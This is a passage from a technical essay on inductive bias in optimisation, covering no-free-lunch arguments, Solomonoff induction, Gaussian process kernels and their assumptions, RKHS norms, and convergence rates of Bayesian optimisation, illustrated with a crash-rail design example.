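Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, defend a similar prior for prediction. They accept that every method needs an inductive bias, a tendency to favour some unseen values over others when the data allow both, and that this bias has to come from outside the data. In their example, a function on the integers 0 to 18 returns 4 at 4, 8 at 8 and 11 at 11. Most people would guess that it returns its input, which gives 0 at 0. The function x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), taken modulo 19, fits just as well and gives 9 at 0. Each function belongs to a family of 361 functions, small enough to satisfy the usual safeguards against overfitting, so those safeguards give no reason to prefer either.

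Their answer is Solomonoff induction, Bayesian prediction with a prior that favours short programs. They measure a program's length relative to everything the predictor already has access to. They prove that another predictor can beat Solomonoff induction only to the extent that its own code already contains information about the data.

Wolpert's reply predates this paper and answers an earlier version of the argument, by Lattimore and Hutter. He wrote that such work picks a particular prior and then finds, unsurprisingly, that algorithms differ under it. The two sides now agree on this point, since Ebtekar and colleagues do not claim to do without a bias, but they disagree over whether that bias has a special standing. The main difficulty is that program length depends on the programming language. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that one can describe any prior as a preference for simplicity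 in some language, and that even a universal prior can distribute its probability arbitrarily over sequences of any fixed length. With 65 crash results, the choice of language could matter as much as the choice of length-scale does.

The crash problem also shows that an objective can be simple in this theory's sense and still be hard to maximise. The engineer's objective is a program already on her computer. Relative to what she has, its description is a file name and a few settings, which is about as simple as an objective can be. She still doesn't know where its maximum is, because each value takes twenty hours to compute. Solomonoff induction is an ideal for unlimited computing power, and with that she would not need Bayesian optimisation.

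### Methods without a stated prior

According to Serafino, a metaheuristic's unwritten prior lies in its search operators and settings. He offers no test of this, but one can ask which objectives each method does well on.

The performance of random search without repeats depends only on how many good thicknesses there are, not on where they lie. If 5 of the 101 thicknesses are good enough, it takes 102/6 = 17 runs on average to find one, whether the five are side by side or far apart. Any other non-repeating rule also takes 17 runs on average over all arrangements of the five, but it takes fewer on some arrangements and more on others.

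On a continuous range, the user of random search must also choose a distribution to sample from, which means assuming something about where good values lie. Suppose a learning rate, the step size for training a neural network, can be anywhere between 0.0001 and 1, and the good values lie between 0.001 and 0.01. Uniform sampling puts about 90 per cent of trials above 0.1, and 20 trials have about a one-in-six chance of hitting the good range. Sampling the logarithm uniformly puts about a quarter of trials in the good range, and 20 trials hit it with probability 99.7 per cent.

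The covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES) draws a batch of candidates from a normal distribution and ranks them by score. It then moves the distribution towards the best candidates and stretches it in the directions that improved the score. Serafino describes this as assuming that the objective has a local second-order shape, like a smooth hill with oval contours. The method suits objectives with one broad hill, including a long, narrow ridge running diagonally across the variables.

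Sampling candidates from a normal distribution that narrows around good designs works badly when the best design is far from the first good one. Suppose the scores form a broad hill around x = 0.3 and a higher, narrow peak beyond x = 0.8. Once the distribution has settled at 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1, each candidate has about a 3 in 10 million chance of landing beyond 0.8. Under a Gaussian process with a short length-scale, the uncertainty there would still be high, and expected improvement would eventually choose a point there.

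CMA-ES assumes less than a GP does about the scale of the scores, because it uses only their order. Taking the logarithm of every score leaves its search unchanged, whereas Jones and his co-authors found that the same step could fix a badly fitting GP. Gelly, Ruette and Teytaud prove that methods that only compare scores are optimal for robust optimisation, where the objective may have undergone any increasing transformation. But using only comparisons limits their speed. Each evaluation shrinks the remaining error by a fixed factor at best, and halving the error takes a number of evaluations at least proportional to the number of variables.

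Gradient methods, which follow the slope uphill or downhill, make similar assumptions. Toussaint's list for them starts with a continuous derivative, without which the slope at one point would be no guide to nearby values. For fast convergence, they also need bounds on the curvature. These assumptions are local, so they don't determine whether the function has another peak elsewhere.

Worst-case analysis needs no explicit prior, but it still depends on an assumption about the objective. The engineer names a class of objectives and picks the rule whose worst result over that class is best. Suppose she assumes that the score never changes faster than L per unit of thickness, and her first two runs return 1 at x = 0 and 0 at x = 1. If L is 2, the highest score still possible is 1.5, at x = 0.25, so she looks there next. If L is 1, no thickness can beat the one she has, and she stops. L plays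 a role like that of the length-scale, and her two results show only that it is at least 1.

For finite problems, von Neumann's minimax theorem connects this approach to priors. The best worst-case rule, which may involve random choices, is also optimal under at least one prior, the one that makes the problem hardest. The seven objectives on a, b and c with at least one pass give an example when two tests are allowed. Testing two thicknesses at random finds a pass with probability at least 2/3 for each objective. No rule can guarantee more, because the hardest prior puts 1/3 on each of 001, 010 and 100, and all two-test rules tie under it. With no restriction on the class, the worst-case approach therefore leads back to a no-free-lunch prior. If she restricts the class to objectives that change value at most once, testing a and then c always succeeds, and this guarantee comes entirely from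 the restriction.

In *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, Belot (2020) studies learners who predict the next digit of an endless string of zeros and ones, again without averaging over problems. Any prediction method eventually stops making mistakes on only countably many strings and fails on uncountably many. For every method, some rival succeeds on a string where it fails, so the learner still has to choose which strings to predict well.

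### What a search rule reveals about its user's beliefs

Watching an optimiser search doesn't reveal a hidden prior, because every non-repeating rule is optimal under the uniform prior. That prior justifies a rule that climbs hills and a rule that descends them equally well, even when the aim is to reach the top. In this sense every optimiser has a prior, but we learn nothing about any particular optimiser from this.

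The same rule can be optimal under many non-uniform priors. With two tests, the rule that tests a and then c fails only on 000 and 010, so it is optimal under any prior that makes 010 no more likely than either 001 or 100, whatever probabilities the other five objectives have.

The inner-product formula supports a more defensible claim, that a rule that does well is aligned with P(f), whatever its user believed. Only three objectives distinguish testing a and then c from testing two thicknesses in random order.

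| Objective | Chance of a pass, testing a then c | Chance of a pass, random order |
|---|---|---|
| 001 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 010 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 100 | 1 | 2/3 |

If testing a and then c does better over many problems, then P(001) + P(100) must be greater than 2 × P(010) for those problems. This is only one inequality, so we learn little else about P(f) from the win. Alabert and colleagues therefore want anyone who proposes an algorithm based on benchmark results to study which common features of the benchmark functions help it win.

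### Choosing a method by its record

The engineer might try to avoid these questions by using whichever method has worked best so far. Wolpert's comparison of cross-validation with anti-cross-validation, which keeps the model that predicted worst, applies to this plan too.

Suppose there are four thicknesses in a row, a to d, and she has seen a, b and c all fail. One model predicts that a rail does the same as its nearest tested neighbour, and the other predicts the opposite. When each result is left out in turn, the first model is right three times and the second never. A scientist who uses cross-validation therefore predicts that d fails, and one who uses anti-cross-validation predicts that d passes. Two objectives fit the data, one where d fails and one where d passes, so each scientist is right on one of them. The same is true for each of the eight possible sets of three results, so each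 scientist is right on 8 of the 16 objectives.

Wolpert says that scientists often argue about priors that favour smooth functions or short descriptions, but not about the prior that makes them prefer the first scientist. They rely on that prior whenever they rank algorithms in a contest with hidden test data.

He makes the same argument about people. Professors Smith and Jones each design a search algorithm for every new problem, and Smith's has usually won. Averaged over all possible worlds, a forecast that Smith will keep winning is no better than a forecast that Jones will start winning, even if Jones has submitted random search every time. Suppose Smith has won all 20 contests so far. If an observer thinks Smith has a fixed but unknown chance of winning, and considers every value of that chance equally likely beforehand, the probability of another win is 21/22, or about 95 per cent.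 If the observer thinks each contest is a separate fair coin flip, it is still 50 per cent. Both observers have seen the same 20 wins, but only the first assumes that past contests are evidence about the next one.

A longer history of solved problems does not remove the need for such an assumption. Ebtekar and colleagues apply the counting argument to whole problems. Suppose the engineer will face 12 problems, each with one of the eight possible objectives on a, b and c, and has fully solved 10 of them. The last two could turn out in 64 ways, and each of the eight objectives comes next in exactly 8 of these. This holds even if the objectives in all ten solved problems changed value at most once.

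Evolution does not supply the missing assumption either. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine a population of creatures, each born with a fixed function on the numbers 0 to 18. A creature survives a day only if its function returns the right answer to that day's input. If the original population contained all functions in equal numbers, only 1 in 19 of the creatures that survive three days will survive a new input on the fourth, which is no better than chance. Selection can pass on a useful bias only if the first population already had one. Ebtekar and colleagues think real populations did, because molecules form simple computing machines more readily than complicated ones.

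Rules with equal averages can still differ head to head, and Wolpert speculates that these differences might one day justify choosing cross-validation over its opposite without an assumption about which functions are likely.

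## What a kernel and a mean function assume

A Gaussian process prior makes its user's beliefs about the objective explicit, which a search rule alone does not. An engineer can therefore work out what those beliefs imply before running any simulations. Each part of the kernel and the mean function adds an assumption that suits some objectives and not others.

### Smoothness

Most users take their kernel from the Matérn family. Its members differ in the smoothness parameter ν, which fixes how many derivatives sampled functions have. For inputs a distance r apart and a length-scale ℓ, Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, give these formulas for the three members in common use:

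ν = 1/2: k(r) = exp(−r/ℓ)

ν = 3/2: k(r) = (1 + √3 r/ℓ) exp(−√3 r/ℓ)

ν = 5/2: k(r) = (1 + √5 r/ℓ + 5r²/3ℓ²) exp(−√5 r/ℓ).

As ν grows without limit, the kernel approaches the squared exponential of the earlier examples. Sampled functions can be differentiated k times for any whole number k below ν, so they have no derivatives for ν = 1/2, one for 3/2, two for 5/2, and derivatives of every order for the squared exponential. A function drawn with ν = 1/2 looks like a share-price chart, jagged at any magnification. With ν = 3/2 it has a slope everywhere, but a plot of the slope would be jagged. Draws with ν = 5/2 look smooth to most people, and draws from the squared exponential look like gentle waves.

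The kernels differ in how fast they fall near r = 0. If two rails differ in thickness by r, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of √(2 − 2k(r)). The table lists this as the typical change, for a length-scale of 0.2.

| Kernel, length-scale 0.2 | Typical change over 0.01 | Typical change over 0.001 | Share of variance in fast waves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matérn, ν = 1/2 | 0.31 | 0.100 | 10% |
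| Matérn, ν = 3/2 | 0.084 | 0.0086 | 0.8% |
| Matérn, ν = 5/2 | 0.064 | 0.0065 | 0.15% |
| Squared exponential | 0.050 | 0.0050 | 0.00000003% |

When ν = 1/2, shrinking the distance tenfold shrinks the change only about threefold. The typical slope therefore rises from 31 to 100 and keeps rising at smaller distances, so the function has no derivative. In the other rows, the change also shrinks about tenfold when the distance does, and the typical slope settles at a finite value, 5 for the squared exponential.

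The last column comes from the spectral density. By Bochner's theorem, any continuous kernel that depends only on the difference between two inputs corresponds to a mixture of waves with random sizes. The spectral density S(s) gives the variance that goes to waves with s cycles per unit of x. For one input, up to a constant factor, it is

Matérn: S(s) ∝ (2ν/ℓ² + 4π²s²)^−(ν + 1/2)

Squared exponential: S(s) ∝ exp(−2π²ℓ²s²).

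At high frequencies, doubling s divides the Matérn density by 4 when ν = 1/2, by 16 when ν = 3/2 and by 64 when ν = 5/2. The squared exponential density falls faster than any power of s. In the table, "fast" means more than one cycle per length-scale. These waves account for a tenth of the variance when ν = 1/2 and about three parts in ten billion under the squared exponential.

Smoothness also changes what the engineer can infer about the function between two results, as in the earlier case where the runs at x = 0 and x = 1 both score 1 and the length-scale is 1.

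| Kernel, length-scale 1 | Forecast at x = 0.5 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Matérn, ν = 1/2 | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| Matérn, ν = 3/2 | 1.06 | 0.41 |
| Matérn, ν = 5/2 | 1.09 | 0.31 |
| Squared exponential | 1.10 | 0.17 |

With ν = 1/2 and a zero mean, the forecast between two positive scores never exceeds the better one, so scores that rise towards a peak from both sides do not raise the forecast at the peak. This prior suits an objective that moves like a random walk, but it wastes information when the score rises and falls steadily, as it often does in a physical simulation.

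The squared exponential, by contrast, is too smooth. In principle, the values of one of its draws on any short stretch determine the rest of the function, which is an unrealistic assumption about a real car. Michael Stein made this kind of objection in 1999, and Rasmussen and Williams report his advice to use the Matérn family for physical processes. They add that ν = 1/2 gives very rough functions, and that values of ν from about 7/2 upwards are probably indistinguishable with noisy data. This leaves 3/2 and 5/2 as the main candidates, and Snoek and colleagues recommended 5/2 for tuning machine-learning models.

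### Length-scale

The length-scale sets how often a sampled function changes course, and counting zero crossings makes this concrete. On the engineer's scale, a crossing is a change from better than expected to worse, or back. If sampled functions have a slope, the expected number of crossings per unit of x is

(1/π) √(−k″(0)/k(0)),

where k″(0) is the second derivative of the kernel at distance zero. For the squared exponential this is 1/(πℓ). On the unit interval, a length-scale of 0.1 gives about 3.2 crossings, 0.2 gives 1.6, and 1 gives 0.3. An engineer who expects the score to change from poor to good and back to poor as the rail thickens should therefore choose a length-scale somewhat below 0.2.

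The same length-scale implies a different expected number of zero crossings under different kernels. At ℓ = 0.2 the formula gives 2.1 for ν = 5/2 and 2.8 for ν = 3/2. For ν = 1/2 the kernel has no second derivative at zero distance, and the expected number is infinite. Once a function drawn from this prior reaches zero, it crosses zero infinitely often in any interval starting at that point, however short.

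The length-scale also affects how good the best design is likely to be. For a prior variance of 1, the expected number of crossings of a level u is the expected number of zero crossings times exp(−u²/2). With the squared exponential and a length-scale of 0.2, the score rises past 2 an average of 0.11 times on the unit interval and starts above 2 at x = 0 with probability 0.02, so the chance that some thickness scores above 2 is at most 13 per cent. With a length-scale of 1 it is at most 4.4 per cent, because the function rises past 2 less often.

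A single length-scale suits a score with a few broad rises and falls, but not one that also ripples because of a resonance in the structure. Twenty crossings would need a length-scale of 0.016. The 65 runs that Jones and colleagues allowed for six variables would then lie about one length-scale apart if they were all spread along a single variable.

With several inputs, the usual kernels give each input its own length-scale. The distance in the formulas becomes

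r² = (x₁ − x₁′)²/ℓ₁² + … + (x_d − x_d′)²/ℓ_d²,

with ℓ set to 1. Suppose the second input is the spacing between welds, with a length-scale of 2 against 0.2 for thickness. Under the squared exponential, moving the weld spacing across its whole range leaves a correlation of 0.88 with the original score, while moving the thickness across its range leaves almost none. A very long length-scale effectively removes an input from the problem.

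Giving each input its own length-scale assumes that the objective's important directions run along the axes. If the score depends only on the difference between two thicknesses, adding 0.5 to both leaves it unchanged. But with a length-scale of 0.2 on each, the kernel gives the two designs a correlation of only 0.002. Rasmussen and Williams describe a more general distance, r² = (x − x′)ᵀM(x − x′), where the matrix M can stretch distances in any direction. With six inputs, a full M has 21 free entries to choose, compared with six length-scales.

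### Signal variance and the mean function

All the kernels so far have variance 1. Multiplying a kernel by a signal variance σ_f² changes how widely scores range without changing the shape of the sampled functions. With exact measurements, the signal variance does not affect the posterior mean, but it scales every posterior standard deviation by σ_f. Under a prior with a small signal variance, designs are very unlikely to score far from the prior mean. Such a prior suits fine adjustments to a mature design but not a search for a radically better one.

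The mean function gives the forecast where there are no results nearby. Under a squared exponential kernel with a length-scale of 0.2, a result at x = 0.4 has a correlation of only 0.01 with the score at x = 1, so the forecast there is almost exactly the mean function's value, m(1). This matters a great deal in optimisation because the search compares the best result so far with those distant forecasts.

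The next table shows the point that expected improvement selects for the second run after a score of 1 at x = 0, using a squared exponential kernel with a length-scale of 0.2.

| Signal standard deviation | Prior mean | Next run under EI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | x = 0.11 |
| 1 | 0 | x = 0.18 |
| 2 | 0 | x = 0.25 |
| 1 | −2 | x = 0.08 |
| 1 | 2 | x = 1 |
| 1 | Unknown constant | x = 1 |

If the engineer expects most rails to score −2, a score of 1 is high, and she should search close to that rail. If she expects most to score 2, the same score is low, and she should search as far from that rail as she can.

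The last row uses the model in Bull's analysis, which puts a flat prior on a constant mean, so every value of the constant is equally plausible in advance. After one result, the best estimate of the constant is that result, so the forecast is 1 at every thickness. Only the uncertainty, √(2 − 2k(r)), varies, so EI rises with distance. This prior suits an engineer with no idea of the typical score, though it lets the first few runs set her expectations for the whole range.

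A constant mean is the cautious choice, because a mean with a shape predicts higher values in some regions than in others before anyone has run a simulation there. If the engineer uses a line that rises by 3 across the range, the forecast for the thickest rail stays high until she tests a rail close to it, however badly the thin rails perform. A shaped mean is worth that risk when she has a reason for the shape, such as a fast approximate simulation of the same crash. If she trusts the current design, she can also use a quadratic that peaks near it.

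The kernel can also express an assumption about the mean. If the mean is an unknown constant with a normal distribution of variance b², the result is a GP with a fixed mean and the kernel k(x, x′) + b². The added b² increases the covariance between every pair of scores, so one good result raises the forecast everywhere.

### Sums, products and cycles

Not every measure of similarity is a kernel. Suppose the engineer wants a correlation of 0.9 between rails a and b, 0.9 between b and c, and 0 between a and c. No random scores can have those correlations, because the first two require the third to be at least 0.62. A kernel must be free of such contradictions for every finite set of points, a condition called positive semidefiniteness. A function invented from scratch may violate this condition, so most people build new kernels from existing ones by rules that preserve it.

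The sum of two kernels is also a kernel. It describes an objective that is the sum of two independent functions, such as a slow trend plus a ripple. For example, the kernel could be 0.8 times a squared exponential with length-scale 1 plus 0.2 times another with length-scale 0.05. After one score of 1, the forecast half a unit away is still 0.71, so the trend carries information across the range. The ripple raises the expected number of zero crossings per unit length from 0.3 to 2.9.

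Adding up squared exponentials with a distribution of length-scales can give the rational quadratic kernel, (1 + r²/2αℓ²)^−α, which suits an objective that varies on many scales at once. With α = 1/2 and ℓ = 0.2, its correlation at a distance of 1 is still 0.20, while that of a squared exponential with the same ℓ is 0.000004. According to Rasmussen and Williams, the Matérn kernels are also mixtures of squared exponentials, as is every kernel that depends only on distance and is valid in any number of input dimensions.

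Kernels can also be added across inputs. If the score is one function of thickness plus another of weld spacing, the kernel is k₁(x₁, x₁′) + k₂(x₂, x₂′). Suppose the engineer gets 0 at (0, 0), 1 at (1, 0) and 0.5 at (0, 1). Under this prior, the score at (1, 1) is certain to be 1.5. The assumption fails if thicker rails help only when the welds are close together. Where it holds, it saves many runs, which is why researchers use additive models for problems with many inputs.

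The product of two kernels is also a kernel. It gives a high correlation only when both factors do. A squared exponential with separate length-scales is already a product of one kernel per input. With length-scales of 0.2, the forecast at (1, 1) given the three results above would be practically 0, with a standard deviation of 1.

Some inputs repeat. If one input is the angle at which the factory mounts a bracket, then 359 degrees is 2 degrees from 1 degree, but an ordinary kernel treats the two as 358 degrees apart. The cure is to place each angle on a circle, at the point (cos x, sin x), and to apply the squared exponential to distances between those points. For an input with period p this gives

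k(x, x′) = exp(−2 sin²(π(x − x′)/p)/ℓ²).

With a length-scale of ℓ = 0.52, about 30 degrees on a circle of radius 1, the periodic kernel gives the scores at 359 and 1 degrees a correlation of 0.998. It makes scores at inputs exactly one period apart identical. For a cycle that drifts, such as daily electricity demand, one can multiply the periodic kernel by a squared exponential with a length-scale of several periods, so that distant cycles are only weakly correlated.

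### Stationarity and warping

A stationary kernel depends only on the difference between two inputs, and together with a constant mean it assumes that the objective varies in the same way everywhere. The Matérn, squared exponential and periodic kernels are all stationary. Stationarity is convenient because what the engineer learns about typical variation in one region applies everywhere else, but the assumption is often false near an optimum or a physical limit.

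The choice of scale matters for the learning rate in the random-search example, which ranges from 0.0001 to 1. On the raw scale, a squared exponential kernel with a length-scale of 0.2 gives a correlation of 0.999 between the scores at 0.001 and 0.01, although training may behave very differently at those two rates. The correlation between the scores at 0.1 and 0.5 is 0.14. On a logarithmic scale, with a length-scale of one fifth of the range, the two correlations become 0.46 and 0.68.

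Taking logarithms is an example of warping, which passes the inputs through a function u and applies an ordinary kernel to the results, k(u(x), u(x′)). The effective length-scale at x is then roughly ℓ/u′(x), so the objective varies quickly where u is steep. If buckling depends sharply on thickness for thin rails but hardly at all for thick ones, the engineer could use u(x) = 1 − (1 − x)³, which is steep near 0 and nearly flat near 1.

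| Pair of thicknesses | Correlation without warping | Correlation with warping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 and 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.999 |

This u is the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution. Other functions in that family are steep in the middle or at the other end, so adjusting two parameters per input gives many shapes, including no warping. A warp that is steep at the wrong end would put the engineer's runs where the score hardly changes.

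It is tempting to make the length-scale a function ℓ(x) and put it straight into the squared exponential formula, but the result is generally not a valid kernel. Mark Gibbs derived one that is. For one input it is

k(x, x′) = √(2ℓ(x)ℓ(x′)/(ℓ(x)² + ℓ(x′)²)) exp(−(x − x′)²/(ℓ(x)² + ℓ(x′)²)).

If the length-scale rises from 0.05 to 1 within a very short stretch, the square root prevents the correlation between points on either side of that stretch from exceeding 0.32, however close together they are. A prior meant only to describe a change in how quickly the function varies therefore also allows something close to a jump.

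The linear kernel, σ₀² + x·x′, is not stationary either. Its draws are straight lines, or planes when there are several inputs, and their prior variance grows with distance from the origin. Doumont, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, prove that with a linear kernel EI always selects a point on the boundary of a box-shaped search space. A linear objective has an optimum there, but EI will never select an interior peak of a nonlinear one.

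### Jumps, categories and structured inputs

Suppose a rail thinner than 0.5 folds up and a thicker one holds, so that the score jumps from −1 at thickness x = 0.49 to 1 at x = 0.51. Under a squared exponential kernel with a length-scale of 0.2, these two results can plausibly come only from a function with an extremely steep slope that continues for some distance. The forecast at x = 0.7 is therefore 12, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Under the Matérn kernel with ν = 1/2, the forecast at x = 0.7 depends only on the nearer result and is 0.39. Draws from the Matérn kernel are jagged everywhere, so it does not describe a single jump very well, but its forecasts do not continue the steep slope beyond the two results.

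If the engineer knows where the jump is, she can warp the input by adding 1 to every thickness above 0.5, which makes the scores on the two sides nearly independent. If not, she can use a kernel whose draws contain steep steps in unknown places. Rasmussen and Williams describe one that arises from a neural network with one hidden layer of infinitely many units. Its draws are sums of S-shaped curves that level off at both ends, and a large variance on the network's input weights makes the curves steep.

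Categories such as steel supplier have no order. If the engineer codes suppliers A, B and C as 0, 0.5 and 1 and uses a length-scale of 0.5, the correlation is 0.61 between A and B but 0.14 between A and C. She has assumed that B lies between A and C, an order that comes only from the alphabet. A better kernel gives correlation 1 to designs with the same supplier and a fixed correlation, say 0.5, to designs with different suppliers. If she multiplies this kernel by one for thickness, a score of 1 for a rail from A can raise the forecast for the same rail from B to 0.5.

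Whole-number inputs cause less trouble, since four welds do lie between three and five. The software may still propose 4.3 welds, but rounding the input before applying the kernel solves this. Inputs that exist only in some designs, such as the depth of an optional second rib, are harder to handle because there is no ordinary distance between a rib of depth 0.3 and no rib.

In chemistry and biology the input may not be a list of numbers. Yu and colleagues give the example of antibodies, where the input is a sequence of amino acids, and say that models for catalysts and molecules often work on graphs. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues, 2025) lists kernels for such inputs. String kernels compare sequences by the substrings they share, and graph kernels compare networks by shared walks or subgraphs. The Tanimoto kernel is common for molecules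 described by lists of features. It divides the number of features two molecules share by the number that at least one of them has, so 20 shared features out of 50 give a similarity of 0.4. This kernel assumes that molecules with similar lists have similar properties, so it does badly when one small change to a molecule destroys its activity.

### Likely draws and members of the RKHS

A kernel can permit a function in two senses. The function may be a likely draw from the prior, or it may belong to the kernel's reproducing-kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) and have a small norm there. The RKHS is a set of functions determined by the kernel, and the norm measures how complex each function is relative to that kernel.

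The kernel itself supplies the building blocks. With one input fixed at x₁, k(x, x₁) is a bump centred on x₁. The RKHS contains every finite weighted sum of such bumps,

f(x) = c₁k(x, x₁) + … + cₙk(x, xₙ),

along with the limits of sequences of such sums that converge in the norm. The squared norm of the sum is cᵀKₙc, where c holds the weights and Kₙ is the matrix of covariances among the centres.

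The posterior mean of a zero-mean GP is one of these sums. With exact measurements, it is the function with the smallest norm that passes through the data, and its squared norm is yᵀKₙ⁻¹y. For scores of 1 at both 0.49 and 0.51, under the squared exponential kernel with length-scale 0.2, the smallest norm is 1.0. For scores of −1 and 1 at the same points, it is 20, because a jump over so short a distance fits the kernel badly.

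Kanagawa and colleagues use the Brownian motion kernel, min(x, x′) on the unit interval, as a running example. Its draws are continuous random walks that start at 0. Its RKHS consists of functions that start at 0 and have a finite squared norm equal to

∫₀¹ f′(x)² dx,

the average squared slope. The line f(x) = x has norm 1, and so does a tent that rises to 0.5 at the midpoint and falls back. The wave sin(2πx) has norm 4.4, and a wave with five cycles has norm 22.

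We can find the norm of a draw by recording it at n equal steps, joining the values with straight lines, and letting the steps shrink. Each step has width 1/n and a random rise with variance 1/n, so its slope has variance n. The squared norm of the joined-up curve is then n on average. This grows without limit as the steps shrink, so the draw itself is too rough to have a finite norm.

The same thing happens with the other usual kernels. On a bounded domain, any function in the RKHS is a weighted sum of fixed basis functions, typically waves of increasing frequency, and its squared norm is the sum of the squared weights. A draw from the GP is a sum of the same functions with independent standard normal weights. The first 100 squared weights add up to about 100, with a standard deviation of about 14. The first 10,000 add up to about 10,000, and the total is infinite.

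Kanagawa and colleagues warn that a growing average is not a proof by itself. They rely on Driscoll's 1973 theorem that a draw belongs to any given RKHS with probability either zero or one. For the kernel's own RKHS, the probability is zero whenever the space is infinite-dimensional, as it is for the Matérn and squared exponential kernels on an interval. On the factory's grid of 101 thicknesses, the space has only 101 dimensions, so every draw belongs to it, with a squared norm of about 101.

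For a Matérn kernel with d inputs, the RKHS is equivalent to the Sobolev space of order ν + d/2, which is roughly the set of functions with that many square-integrable derivatives. The draws have smoothness of only ν, so they are half a derivative too rough for the RKHS with one input and three derivatives too rough with six. When ν = 5/2, draws with one input belong to the RKHS of a rougher Matérn kernel, one with ν below 2. With six inputs, that rougher kernel would need a negative ν, so no Matérn RKHS contains the draws. Draws from the squared exponential kernel also lie outside its RKHS, but in spaces only slightly larger.

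The length-scale has a different role in each of the two senses. Bull's analysis implies that changing a Matérn kernel's length-scale changes the norms of the functions in the RKHS but not which functions belong to it. Knowing whether a function belongs to the RKHS therefore doesn't help the engineer judge the length-scale. She would have to judge it from the size of the function's norm.

Theorems about Bayesian optimisation assume one sense or the other. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence Rate of Noisy Bayesian Optimization with Expected Improvement*, call them the Bayesian setting, where the objective is a draw from the prior, and the frequentist setting, where it is in the RKHS with norm at most some number B. Under the Brownian motion kernel, the tent has norm 1, so any frequentist theorem with B ≥ 1 covers it. But no draw is made of two straight lines, so a theorem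 that holds for almost every draw can fail for the tent. A frequentist theorem does not apply to a typical draw, because a typical draw is not in the RKHS.

The two assumptions also justify error bars in different ways. If the objective is a draw, then about 95 per cent of the time the true score lies within two posterior standard deviations of the forecast. If it is a member of the RKHS, then with exact measurements

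|f(x) − μₙ(x)| ≤ ‖f‖ σₙ(x)

at every x, with certainty, where ‖f‖ is the norm. Kanagawa and colleagues explain that the posterior standard deviation is both the root-mean-square error over draws and the worst error over functions with norm 1.

After one score of 1 at x = 0, the engineer with a length-scale of 1 had a forecast of 0.88 at the midpoint, with a standard deviation of 0.47. If the norm of her objective is at most B = 2, the score there must lie between −0.06 and 1.82. But her data give only a lower limit for the norm, here 1, so she has to guess B, and the guarantee can fail if her guess is too low. The Bayesian statement needs no B, but it holds on average over objectives drawn from exactly her prior, and she has only one objective.

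The posterior mean always lies in the RKHS, even when the objective is a draw that does not. This is possible because functions in the RKHS can approximate a draw arbitrarily closely, with norms that grow as the approximation improves. Results for members of the RKHS often have counterparts for draws, and vice versa, but each needs its own proof. Bull's convergence rates for EI with exact measurements covered only members of the RKHS, and fourteen years later Wang and colleagues proved the same rates for draws.

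## How fast the search goes when the prior fits

If the engineer's assumption about smoothness is right, it largely determines how many runs she needs. Bull proved the basic result in 2011, for evaluations without noise. He took every objective in a kernel's RKHS whose norm is at most some number R, and asked how small a search rule can make its simple regret on the worst of them. With d input variables and a kernel of smoothness ν, the best achievable worst-case regret after n evaluations shrinks in proportion to

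n^(−ν/d).

No rule has a faster rate, even if its user knows R.

### Why no rule can be faster

The proof uses objectives that are zero everywhere except for one narrow bump. The arithmetic is easy for the Brownian motion kernel, whose squared norm is the average squared slope. A tent-shaped bump of width w and height h has a slope of 2h/w on one side and −2h/w on the other, so its squared norm is 4h²/w. If the norm can be at most 1, the tent can be at most √w/2 high.

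Suppose the engineer has ten runs. Divide the range of thicknesses into 20 intervals of width 0.05, and consider 20 possible objectives, each zero except for a tent of height 0.11 on one of the intervals. Ten runs can touch at most ten tents, so if they all return 0, at least ten objectives still fit the data. Any deterministic rule therefore misses some tent in all ten runs, which leaves a simple regret of 0.11. A rule that makes random choices misses some tent at least half the time, so its expected regret on that objective is at least half the tent's height.

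With 1,000 runs, the argument uses 2,000 tents of width 0.0005, each up to 0.011 high. A hundred times as many runs reduce the unavoidable regret tenfold, which is Bull's rate for ν = 1/2 and one variable.

For a Matérn kernel in d dimensions, the norm of a bump of height h and width w is proportional to h/w^ν, so a bump of fixed norm can be about w^ν high. About w^(−d) bumps fit side by side, so fitting 2n of them requires a width proportional to n^(−1/d), which makes the height proportional to n^(−ν/d).

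A crude strategy achieves the same rate. The engineer spreads all n runs evenly before seeing any results, fits a smooth function through the scores and reports the point where the fit is highest. Every design is then within about n^(−1/d) of a run, and the error of the fit is at most a constant multiple of that distance to the power ν. Her regret is at most twice the largest error of the fit.

In the worst case, then, choosing each run based on earlier results does not improve the rate. Bull still expected any good adaptive rule to beat the crude strategy in practice, and he suggested that a better standard of performance might not make naive methods look so successful.

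### What smoothness buys

To make the error ten times smaller, the engineer must multiply her evaluations by 10^(d/ν). The table ignores constants.

| Input variables | ν = 1/2 | ν = 3/2 | ν = 5/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 22 | 6 |
| 6 | 10¹² | 10,000 | 250 |
| 10 | 10²⁰ | 4.6 million | 10,000 |

In two dimensions, assuming ν = 5/2 instead of 1/2 reduces the factor from 10,000 to about 6. With ten variables, the factor for ν = 5/2 is 10,000 again, so adding eight variables cancels the gain from the smoother kernel. For the six-variable crash problem, multiplying the 65 runs by 250 would take about 37 years on one computer.

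These factors apply once the runs are close enough together to follow the objective's ups and downs. How soon that happens depends on the length-scales, which affect the constants but not the rate. The squared exponential kernel corresponds to infinite ν, so its error can shrink faster than any fixed power of n. *Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound Achieves Nearly Optimal Regret* (2025) listed the exact best rate for this kernel as an open problem.

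### The rate of expected improvement

Vazquez and Bect (2007), in *Convergence properties of the expected improvement algorithm*, proved that for every objective in the RKHS, EI with a fixed prior eventually evaluates arbitrarily close to every point, including the maximum. Their proof covers the Matérn kernels but not the squared exponential, under which the uncertainty at a point can vanish without any evaluations nearby. The proof does not give a convergence rate.

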